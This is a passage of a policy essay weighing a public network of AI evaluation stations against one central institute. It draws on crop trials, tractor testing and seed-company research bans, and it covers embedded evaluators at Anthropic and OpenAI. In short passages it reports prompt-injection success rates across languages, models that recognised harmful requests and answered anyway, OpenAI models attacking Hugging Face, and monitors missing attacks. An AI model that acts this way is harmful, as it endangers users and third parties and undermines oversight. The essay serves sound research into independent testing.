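Two proposals would involve universities in AI, but neither would have them test models. *Abraham Lincoln set off an education revolution in 1862* (Hagerott, Harker and Krishnan, 2025) proposes a national system of colleges to train people for AI, funded by a tax on technology companies. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asks Congress to help land-grant institutions with technical assistance, demonstration projects and youth programmes, according to ECOP Monday Minute's *National AI Legislative Framework Calls Out Land-grant Institutions* (2026).

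### Evaluation as a public good

The economic argument for public money comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They describe a benchmark score as

score = quality + bias + noise / B

The reader wants to know quality. Bias includes distortions such as a model having seen the questions in training. B measures how well the benchmark distinguishes between the best current models. It falls as models improve, because a question that every model gets right can't be used to rank them. The Illinois farm benchmark already has this problem. Raising B again requires new questions close to the limit of what the best models can do, and few people can write them.

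A benchmark's owner pays the whole cost of those questions but receives only a fraction of their value, because anyone can read the published scores for free. Suppose, for illustration, that at a quantity of B units, one more unit is worth 10 − B to society and costs B to produce. The best quantity for society is 5 units, where the value and cost of one more unit are equal. An owner who captures a fifth of the value stops at about 1.7 units, where (10 − B)/5 = B.

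This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that owners capture only part of the value, but the assumption is plausible. Owners could capture more by selling services to developers, but they would then depend on the companies they measure. Esposito and Zhang instead recommend lasting public or quasi-public investment, independent governance, open procedures and secret live questions. One institute could do all of that, so their argument supports public funding but doesn't show that there should be several stations.

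None of these projects and proposals has all five features. Local authority and open results are the hardest to find.

| Project or proposal | Public money | Several sites | Local authority over tests | Shared protocol | Open results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDA proving grounds | Yes, perhaps with entry fees | Planned | None announced | Yes | Partly |
| Illinois farm benchmark | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
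| EU testing facilities | At least half | Yes | Plans follow each client's goals | No | No, the client gets the report |
| Health AI laboratories (abandoned) | Never settled | About 30 planned | Never settled | Planned | Planned |
| TEST AI Act | Yes | Possibly | No | Yes | Strategy only |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Limited by company confidentiality |
| Frazier's AI extension service | Yes | Yes | No testing | No testing | No testing |

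### The argument for a network

The case for building a network rests on six premises:

1. Buyers and the public need evidence about frontier models that developers do not control.
2. Public stations can be independent of developers and of politics.
3. Their funding can last.
4. Many sites add something that one site lacks.
5. Stations can coordinate their work, and readers can compare their results.
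6. Stations can obtain the access, security and skill that the work requires.

If all six premises are true, a public network could provide independent evaluation that continues from one model to the next, though it might not be worth the cost. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were unrelated, the chance that all six are true would be only about 26%. But they are related (steady funding makes it easier to hire skilled people, for example), so the chance is probably higher than that.

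Buyers of AI may not want independent tests much, even though they seem to need the evidence. The intended users of the hospital laboratories did not much want tests before purchase. Buyers of AI can also try a product on their own work in an afternoon and cancel the subscription if they are disappointed, which buyers of fertilizer could not do.

But such a trial misses rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand uses, a buyer who tries it a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A trial also misses harm to other people. A criminal who uses a model to commit fraud may be satisfied with it, but the victims had no say in choosing it. The premise is therefore stronger for the public than for buyers, and strongest for risks that no customer has a reason to look for.

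The remaining premises differ in what happens if they fail. If the funding lasts only five years, the stations will still have produced five years of results. If extra sites add nothing, the argument supports one institute rather than a network.

### The case for one strong institute

*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development centre. The government funds such a centre and sets its goals, but an outside organisation runs it and hires its staff, as Caltech does at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA.

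The Federation's most concrete argument is about pay. People who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay limit for nearly all government employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times it. A centre outside the civil service could pay more. It could also offer the freedom to publish and to work on basic questions, which has drawn some industry researchers to universities despite much lower salaries.

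The Federation also wants one body to develop a standard science of measurement, so that people can compare models and so that American methods can shape international standards. The same staff would respond quickly to urgent security problems. Some would hold security clearances so they could, for instance, find out whether a model could leak particular secrets. This work is easier to arrange in one organisation than in a dozen.

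For scale, the Federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and $130 million a year. Dividing that equally among 50 states would give each station 14 people and $2.6 million. A station that small could not do much frontier testing alone, because the Federation expects computing for a national evaluation effort to cost millions of dollars a year by itself. Ten stations would have 70 people and $13 million each, which is closer to the Federation's smaller option of dozens of staff and a few tens of millions of dollars a year. These figures are a good reason not to copy the 50-state pattern, but they don't rule out a smaller network.

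Independence is the weaker part of the plan. The Federation describes such centres as independent of commercial interests, yet this one would also promote American AI exports and help keep American companies the trusted suppliers of AI worldwide. Its staff would face an awkward choice when an American model did badly. The Federation also acknowledges that closer oversight of the Energy Department's centres led to complaints of micromanagement, so working outside the civil service does not guarantee freedom from the sponsor's control.

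A country could have both a central laboratory and stations, with the laboratory handling classified work and maintaining the shared protocol. But the money for each new station could instead pay for another researcher or more computing at the laboratory. To justify that cost, the stations have to find things that a larger laboratory staff would miss.

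## What testing in many places adds

Crop scientists test at many sites because varieties respond differently to the same change in soil or weather. If they all responded alike, scientists could rank them for a whole state from one good site. But a hybrid that yields most in a wet valley may do badly on dry, sandy ground where another hybrid loses little yield. Plant breeders call this genotype-by-environment interaction (a genotype is a plant's genetic make-up).

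Suppose a northern and a southern area plant equal acreages of corn. Hybrid A yields 200 bushels an acre in the north and 120 in the south, while hybrid B yields 180 and 150. A station that tested only in the north would recommend A to everyone, and farmers would average 160 bushels an acre. If the station tested in both areas but published only the averages, everyone would choose B and get 165. If it published the results for each area, northern farmers would plant A, southern farmers would plant B, and the average would be 175. Publishing local results therefore accounts for 10 of the 15 bushels gained.

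Now suppose B yields only 110 in the south. The gap between the hybrids still varies from place to place, but A wins at both sites, so testing only in the north would have been enough to pick the better hybrid. *Genetic Dissection of Phosphorus Use Efficiency and Genotype-by-Environment Interaction in Maize* gives breeders the rule that a few representative sites are enough if the ranking stays the same everywhere. If the ranking reverses, they have to test in every environment where they want to find the best variety.

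Examples of rankings changing between sites are easy to find. In 2017, researchers grew the same set of winter wheat lines at eight sites in Nebraska and one in Kansas, and a different line ranked first at each site, according to *GWAS revealed effect of genotype × environment interactions for grain yield*. When many lines are about equally good, luck alone will produce different winners, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

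In *Assessing the Impact of Yield Plasticity on Hybrid Performance in Maize*, Davis, Coffey and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the reversals in rank that matter from near-ties. They grew 122 corn hybrids in 34 environments across 700 miles of Nebraska and Iowa, with varying amounts of water and fertilizer, and estimated how each hybrid's yield responded as conditions improved. They predicted that 14.6% of pairs would swap ranks between the poorest environment and the best, but about two-thirds of those pairs were within 10 bushels an acre of each other even in the best environment. Reversals big enough to change a breeder's choice were rare, and they suggest that breeders might manage with fewer sites.

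Among their hybrids, however, the average release year of the two parent lines ranged from 1934 to 2000, and the newer hybrids tended to beat the older ones everywhere. Hybrids that compete for sales in the same year perform more similarly, so local conditions can more easily change their ranking. The same may be true of frontier models that rival developers release within months of one another.

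### One laboratory for tractors

Tractors needed far fewer test sites. In 1916 a Nebraska farmer, Wilmot Crozier, bought a tractor that did not perform as advertised. He joined the state legislature and helped write a 1919 law making the University of Nebraska responsible for testing manufacturers' claims. The university completed its first test in April 1920, according to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory (2020). In those years its engineers measured how hard a tractor could pull, how much power it could deliver to other machines through a belt, and how much fuel it burned.

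Nebraska ended up testing tractors for the whole country after a proposal for federal testing failed. In April 1919 manufacturers voted to ask the US Department of Agriculture to measure horsepower and certify the results, but the agriculture committee in Congress thought a federal agency should not do this, according to Gas Engine Magazine's *The Nebraska Tractor Test Law, 1919-1927*.

The law applied only in Nebraska, which was still the only state with such a law in 1986. A speaker in the Nebraska Legislature (1986) explained that no company could sell a tractor of 20 horsepower or more there until the laboratory had tested a stock model. But according to the laboratory itself, tractors without a successful Nebraska test became hard to sell in other states too. Buyers elsewhere could use the results because an engine delivers about the same power in Ohio as in Nebraska.

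The laboratory could also keep conditions steadier than any field trial can. From 1956 its tractors pulled their loads along a concrete track. But farmers plough soil, and in 2020 the laboratory was still working on how its measurements relate to the power that implements need in the field.

Manufacturers that also sold in Europe had to repeat their tests there, at stations that followed the codes of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These manufacturers pressed Nebraska to stop requiring both tests, and in 1986 the state agreed to recognise results from OECD stations. Twenty-nine countries now follow the codes, and about 25 have active stations, according to the Nebraska Tractor Test Laboratory. Manufacturers have each tractor tested in the country where they build it. Once the report has official approval, every participating country must accept it.

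The tractor stations therefore save companies the cost of shipping tractors and repeating tests. They do not add to what buyers know about a particular tractor, because one test is enough. Official variety trials grow the same hybrids at several sites because results may differ from site to site.

### Is a frontier model more like corn or a tractor?

If users in Nairobi and Nebraska ask the same model in English to prove the same theorem, their location should make no difference. One laboratory could test that kind of ability, and other countries could accept the result, as they do with tractor tests.

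Testers in different places would have to be sure that they were testing the same product. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, notes that the same model can answer the same question differently through a chat app, a direct connection or an intermediary. Some of these routes may use a different version of the model or add their own instructions.

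Language makes a larger difference. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that several families of models refused 88% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training text, 79% in a middle group and only 44% in languages with little. Signals inside the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in most of the 23 languages, so the models seem to have detected the harm and answered anyway.

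Other tests have found smaller gaps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the joint exercise in which Singapore ran two models in ten languages. The models' safety scores in other languages were within about 10 to 15% of their English scores. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model with the same 75 harmful prompts in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts in the other five languages. Software did both the translating and the scoring, so some of those 35 may be mistakes.

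None of these tests covers the newest frontier models, and the gap may well shrink as developers train models in more languages. But a small average gap can hide large gaps on specific risks. In French, the two models in the joint exercise had overall scores within about 1% of their English scores. They did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French at protecting private information and 8 to 10 points worse at resisting prompt injection, an attack that inserts instructions to override the model's original ones. In Japan's own tests, such attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

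A buyer who only wants to know which model is better may not need to test in every language. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two models as agents in nine languages, with about 156 tasks in each. The larger model passed more of the safety tasks in every language, as in the example where hybrid A wins at both sites, so testing in any one language would have identified the safer model.

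In April 2026, a CEIAS researcher asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories, first in English and then in Mandarin, and counted how often the answers adopted Chinese official positions. On the ten most sensitive topics, Zhipu's GLM-5 did this in 8% of its English answers and 62% of its Mandarin ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did it in roughly 14% in both languages, so GLM-5 performed better than Qwen in English but much worse in Mandarin. The researcher asked each question only once and used an AI model to score the answers, but GLM-5's 54-point gap between languages is unlikely to be noise.

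Finding this reversal did not require a testing station in China. Neither did CAISI's results on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The ranking of frontier models, like that of corn varieties, can change with the conditions. But a central laboratory can reproduce many of the conditions that affect models, such as the language of a question, while an agronomist in Nebraska can't reproduce Iowa's soil and weather.

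### What local testers can notice

Local knowledge matters most when deciding what to ask and what counts as a good answer. In the joint exercise, Canada's institute judged answers in Cantonese as a Hong Kong immigrant in Canada might see them. One prompt was meant to catch models that help people infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so the request was legal there. A model that refused would have looked safe in the original test but been wrong about Canadian law.

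Testers also disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. Vij and colleagues describe similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to help a criminal, but the French reviewer disagreed. More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the models' answers, but the rest show that scores also depend on the reviewer.

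Some failures matter to users without being unsafe. One of the two agents that Seah and colleagues tested answered in the language of the task almost every time. The other did so only about half the time in Telugu, which makes it much less useful to someone who reads only Telugu.

Local testers may also include models that others overlook. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested how well models sort harmful requests into ten categories. Sunflower Qwen3.5 27B, a model adapted for African languages, scored 58% in English and 55% in the African languages. A laboratory that tested only models from the five or so frontier developers would have left Sunflower out.

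A central laboratory could do all of this without separate stations with their own computers. It could hire Telugu speakers and Canadian lawyers. It could also use tasks and judgements from partners abroad, as the lead institutes did in the joint exercises.

A local station adds the power to decide what is worth testing. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the agent exercise, about 6% of the set, and Adan and colleagues note that the scoring and analysis still followed the lead institute's framework. A Kenyan station with its own budget could have spent a year on fraud. A state station in the US could do the same with the local benefits system. Headquarters could order such work, but only if someone there knew it was needed and gave it priority. The argument for local stations is therefore stronger for law, public services and fraud than for mathematics or programming.

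### Protection against losing a site

A second reason to have several sites is that one may fail. In 1956 the organisers of the Iowa Corn Yield Test divided the state into 12 districts and planted two fields in each. *The 1956 Iowa corn yield test* (Hutchcroft and Robinson, 1957) reports that drought ruined six of the 24 fields. Each was in a different district, so every district still had at least one field to harvest.

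In 1933, the organisers of Iowa's corn yield test cut the number of fields from 12 to nine to save money, leaving one for each district. The next year, drought destroyed the field in south-western Iowa, where the temperature reached 100°F on at least 35 days, as Robinson and Bryan (1935) report in *Iowa Corn Yield Test Results for 1934*. Farmers there got no local result, but the organisers could still publish an average for southern Iowa based on the other two fields.

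Even the 1956 result involved some luck. If the six fields lost to drought had been chosen at random from the 24, the chance of every district keeping at least one would have been only about 44%. In a real drought the chance is lower, because fields in the same district are likely to be dry at the same time.

An AI testing station could close because its funding ended, its staff left or a developer cut off its access. It could also stay open but give in to pressure to withhold a bad result. In either case, another station that had run the same test could still publish. Similarly, the United States took part in the first two joint exercises but not the third, and Adan and colleagues record that the other nine institutes carried on without it.

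This protection has limits. If all the stations depended on one federal budget, a single vote in Congress could close them together, and a developer that blocked one station could block them all. A network also has to choose between protection and coverage, since 24 stations could examine 24 local subjects once or 12 subjects twice. Tests that only one station runs are the main reason for giving stations local authority, but like the Iowa districts in 1934, they have no backup.

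### Averaging out errors

Several stations together might also produce a more accurate score than one alone. Suppose each station's score for a model is typically wrong by s points, and the correlation between any two stations' errors is r. The value of r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every station makes the same error.

Averaging the scores of n stations means adding up their errors and dividing by n. The variance (the square of the typical error) then has n terms for the stations' own errors, each equal to s². It also has n(n − 1) terms for pairs of stations, each equal to rs². Dividing the total by n² gives

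variance of the average = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

The second part shrinks as the network adds stations. The first part, rs², stays the same however many there are. If a single station is typically wrong by 6 points, the average is typically wrong by the following amounts:

| Number of stations | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
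| 10 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Ten stations cut the typical error from 6 points to 1.9 if their errors are unrelated, but only to 4.4 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second result is slightly worse than two stations with unrelated errors would give.

High correlations occur in practice. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine AI models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the same mathematics, the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority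 vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

Testing stations could do better than AI judges if their staff wrote their own questions and scored the answers. But a network that gave every station the same questions, harness and AI scorer would repeat the same mistakes in all the results.

Crop trials avoid much of this problem because planting the same hybrids by the same method in another field tests them in new soil and weather, whereas asking an AI model the same questions in another city tests almost nothing new. Suppose a model can answer 70% of all the questions a tester might reasonably ask, and ten stations each ask it the same 200. Their combined score would have a typical error of about 3.2 points from the chance selection of questions, the same as with one station. If each station wrote its own 200 questions, that error would fall to about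 1 point.

A central laboratory could also write 2,000 questions, but its staff might all overlook the same thing. Ten stations would have an advantage only if their staff made different assumptions about what to ask. Repeating another station's test exactly can catch a software fault or a dishonest report, but it doesn't add new evidence.

Some shared errors do no harm when readers only want to compare models. If every station scores every model five points too low, the ranking stays the same. Errors that favour particular models are more serious. They can arise when a developer has trained its model on the questions, or when an AI model does the scoring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI scorers overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accept wrong answers that they would also have given.

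A network with ten stations and a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reduce its error more by making its stations less alike than by building more of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 would cut the typical error from 4.4 points to 3.2, while adding 40 stations of the same kind would cut it only to 4.3.

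## Independence from the companies being tested

Having more stations does not protect a testing network's independence if a developer can stop all of them from testing its model. American seed companies once had similar power over public scientists' research on their seeds.

For most of the history of the experiment stations, a scientist who wanted to test seed, fertilizer or a pesticide could buy some. But buyers of genetically modified seed in the United States and Canada had to sign an agreement not to use it for research. By 2009 Monsanto, Pioneer and Syngenta had imposed such terms for about a decade, according to Scientific American's *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* A university therefore needed the company's permission to plant even one experimental plot.

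The ban covered much of the country's farmland. More than half the corn that US farmers planted in 2008 was engineered to make its own insecticide, and nearly all the soybeans were engineered to survive the weedkiller glyphosate.

In February 2009, 24 scientists who studied corn insects at public institutions in 17 states complained to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates crops that make insecticide. They wrote that "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions", and asked the EPA to make companies lift their ban on such research by public scientists. They withheld their names from the public record because nearly all needed the industry's cooperation to do their work. A year later, nine scientists gave a fuller account under their own names in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* (Sappington, Ostlie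 and colleagues, 2010). They included Elson Shields of Cornell University, who had spoken for the original group.

### How the need for permission affected research

Comparisons between companies were especially difficult. To compare corn from five companies, a university had to negotiate five agreements, and any company could withdraw its seed if the results looked bad. If each company decided independently and had a 90% chance of staying in, the chance of keeping all five would be only 59%.

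Scientific American reports a number of cases in which a seed company implicitly approved an experiment, then blocked publication because the results were unflattering. This makes the published results misleading as well as fewer. Suppose a hybrid yields 200 bushels an acre, and trial results follow a bell curve around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 bushels. If the company allows scientists to publish only results above 200, the published figures will average about 208, even though every trial was honest.

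Shields also told the EPA that companies decided whether to grant permission partly by how friendly they thought a scientist was. Scientists who wanted to keep testing the companies' seed therefore had a reason to be careful about what they concluded.

Scientists had to ask permission again before following up anything unexpected, and they could not be sure that a company would let them finish a study lasting several years. Many never started, because they were wary of proposing such experiments in federal grant applications and because universities often refused to let them begin without a guarantee that the company would not interrupt. A count of refused requests would therefore miss much of the research that the ban prevented.

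The restrictions also affected who could advise the government. The EPA relies on panels of outside experts, and it excluded many of the most experienced insect scientists because their agreements with seed companies looked like ties to industry. Many of them would not have needed those agreements if they could have tested seed already on sale. So the EPA lost both independent data and some of the people best able to interpret the companies' data.

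Sappington and colleagues argued that because companies had used their power over research before, readers had reason to doubt any study of modified crops, even one that no company had interfered with. They did not say that the published research was bad.

### The seed trade's principles of 2009

The companies wanted some control because they had spent heavily on developing the seed and feared that rivals would copy it or exploit unfavourable comparisons. They also wanted to keep unqualified researchers away because campaigners against modified crops were ready to publicise any bad result, including one from a poorly designed study.

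These reasons don't justify such a broad ban. A company can forbid copying without forbidding anyone to measure yield, and a field comparison with a rival's corn reveals no trade secret. The scientists had for years accepted secrecy agreements when they tested products still in development, but they objected to similar restrictions on seed that any farmer could buy.

In June 2009 the American Seed Trade Association, which represents seed companies, invited both sides to a meeting in Ames, Iowa, and drafted principles for research agreements. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement with each university or public agency, whose scientists could then do most kinds of research on seed already on sale without asking permission each time. The association approved the principles in September, seven months after the complaint.

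They were voluntary, and antitrust law prevented the association from requiring all its members to adopt them uniformly. The scientists wanted the ban removed from the bag tags, but the companies refused for competitive reasons, so the agreements with universities would override the tags instead. A single company could still spoil a comparison of the whole market by not taking part.

The wording of the principles was also ambiguous. Scientists sometimes breed colonies of toxin-resistant insects to find out how quickly a pest might adapt to a toxin. Two of the large companies said informally that the principles allowed this, but two others said they did not.

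Later evidence is mostly favourable, though thin. *Do Seed Companies Restrict Research?* (2013), a review of press coverage, found that by 2011 the three big companies had reached agreements with the US Department of Agriculture and many universities. The only restriction on publishing was that scientists give reasonable notice, but some still complained that the industry was "driving the bus." By 2013 a journalist at Grist, an environmental magazine, was reporting that the agreements worked well. Monsanto's covered every university in the country, while the other two companies still had separate agreements with particular universities.

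Monsanto claimed that many of its agreements were already in place when the scientists complained, and that the scientists had not known about them. If so, ignorance was part of the problem, but permission does little to encourage research if scientists haven't heard of it. None of this coverage reports how many studies went ahead or how many a company stopped. The principles seem to have solved most of the practical problem, but the companies could still withdraw their permission later.

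### Three routes to a product

Testers can buy a product, accept one that a company volunteers, or rely on a law that requires the company to submit it. Companies can block each route in a different way.

| Route | Example from farming | How a company can stop the test | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Connecticut's fertilizer samples | Forbid testing in the terms of sale | An ordinary customer account |
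| Invitation | Ohio's corn trial | Decline to enter, or withdraw | A contract between developer and evaluator |
| Legal duty | Nebraska's tractor law | Leave the market or get the law changed | The EU's power to demand access to a model |

Canadian law requires breeders to have results from official merit trials, which include disease ratings, before they can register a new crop variety. The federal agriculture department and universities host and support these trials, according to Seed Manitoba's *Variety Development*. The department also breeds its own varieties, so it helps run trials in which they compete.

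A law that requires testing does not guarantee that anyone will be available to do it. Seed Manitoba, which publishes comparisons of crop varieties for farmers, warns that if public stations close or leave posts empty, the trials will have fewer entries and produce less local data. The department has signalled for years that it wants to stop developing finished varieties, which could also weaken the trials.

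The European Union requires more than a test. Under a 2002 directive, a new variety of a major field crop must have satisfactory "value for cultivation and use" before a country can add it to the list of varieties that companies may sell. Officials compare it with varieties already on the list, and they may overlook a weakness in one trait if the variety is superior in others. This protects farmers from poor seed, but it requires officials to decide how to weigh traits such as disease resistance and yield against each other.

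An AI law, like Connecticut's fertilizer law, could require testing without setting a pass mark. That would suit testing stations better than the European system would, because there is no agreed way to combine a frontier model's many scores into one verdict.

### Buying access to a model

Most outside testers of AI already buy access to the models, and they face fewer restrictions than buyers of modified seed did in 2009. Developers generally don't forbid customers to measure how well a model performs, but their terms of service commonly forbid bypassing its safeguards or reverse-engineering it. A safety tester has to try to bypass the safeguards to find out whether a criminal could. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who do this risk losing their access or facing legal threats.

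AI testers have less control over what they test than a scientist with a bag of seed, because the model usually stays on the developer's computers. The developer can close a testing station's account halfway through a test or change the model without changing its name. It could also recognise the station's account and give it better answers than other customers get. Connecticut's chemists guarded against special samples by buying from ordinary dealers. A testing station could buy some of its access through cloud companies that resell the model, and check whether the answers match those it gets directly from the developer.

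Models that developers release for download are an exception. A station that has a copy can keep testing it for years, and the developer cannot switch it off.

Proposed "safe harbours" would protect researchers who test in good faith. To be useful, a safe harbour must include the developer's promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts. A station without access cannot test anything, even if it is safe from lawsuits. Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) reports that experts at a workshop held by Stanford, MIT and Princeton called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

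Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to create safe harbours that apply only to researchers who follow established good practice. They also want to avoid cases where someone is harmed and no one is liable. These conditions are reasonable, because a researcher who finds a way to make a model help with a cyberattack should not be able to publish the working method and then claim immunity.

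The discussion draft that came before the House in June 2026 offered stronger protection to fewer people. Kalkar and colleagues point out that it would have made licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. A public station would have needed a licence to qualify, and an individual university researcher would probably have had no protection.

Even with full legal protection, customers can test only what a developer sells. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Developers also use models internally long before releasing them, and the risk then depends partly on the company's own monitoring and procedures.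 Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the limitation is real. Seed trials have the same limitation, since they measure only the hybrid that reaches the field.

### Being invited inside

An invitation can provide earlier and deeper access, on terms that the developer accepts. The main attempt to say what those terms should be is AEF-1, a standard of minimum operating conditions that Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 and the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, a credible independent evaluation needs:

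- enough technical access, which means at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally a view of its internal workings;
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests;
- enough time to be thorough;
- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results;
- openness about the methods.

An evaluator with two days and a fixed list of questions would have too little access and time, even if it could publish everything it wrote. AEF-1 is useful because it reveals such shortcomings. But it assumes the evaluator already has access, so it cannot help a station that a developer has turned away.

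The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes how its members arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". The company's own teams first assess what a model can do and then how well the safeguards work. Outsiders may confirm or supplement these assessments. Like the seed trade's principles, this guidance describes good practice among companies that choose to follow it, and each company decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

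In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, "employee-like" access. These embedded evaluators would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and study the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them with the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

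An important weakness in the comparison with banks is that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei had named. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Kalkar and colleagues describe a wider version of this problem, in which the few qualified evaluators know the companies' staff socially and tend to think about AI risk in the same way.

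Anthropic began giving a METR team access to its internal AI tools in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

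Invited evaluators can produce evidence that a customer never could. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment alarmed some people in the field and led to calls for regulation. This counts against the idea that embedded evaluators are only there for show, but it doesn't answer Gyges's objection, because Anthropic could still decline to invite METR back.

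### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

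The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person who knew about past dealings told Reuters that the details a company most wants to protect are sometimes the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. For example, an evaluator might find that a monitoring system misses a certain kind of attack. The company could reasonably ask to keep the attack method secret, but removing the whole finding would leave the public thinking the monitoring worked.

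In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) recounts what both companies told Reuters. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when the cuts were large.

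Under Anthropic's distinction, a public station would be a newcomer, so its first reports would need the company's approval. The company would also decide when the station had learned enough to publish without approval.

On 16 November OpenAI announced four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI pays for the computing. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request.

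Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version, but the public will learn nothing directly about internal-only models, which outsiders have the least chance to examine. This weakens one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

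Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will compare its working conditions with AEF-1. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work. The seed scientists had no comparable arrangement. A reader who knows that a company refused access can at least treat a favourable report with caution.

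The pilot still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule might well deter an employee with a safety complaint from making contact.

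OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it and the evaluators are good, but concludes that it breaks Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. An invitation is a poor foundation for a public institution because OpenAI could narrow its offer between September and November without breaking any law.

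Comparing models would be even harder. If each developer negotiates separate terms and bars evaluators from working at a competitor at the same time, no team can test two unreleased models side by side on the same questions. Seed scientists had the same problem when they needed a separate agreement from every company. A network could assign a different station to each developer, but then differences between the stations might explain part of any gap in scores.

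Better contracts would help, although developers would still have to agree to them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that both sides settle access rights before a review begins, so that the developer can't restrict them once the evaluators find something worrying. The contract should also cover the handling of sensitive information, conflicts of interest and legal protection.

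### A legal duty to give access

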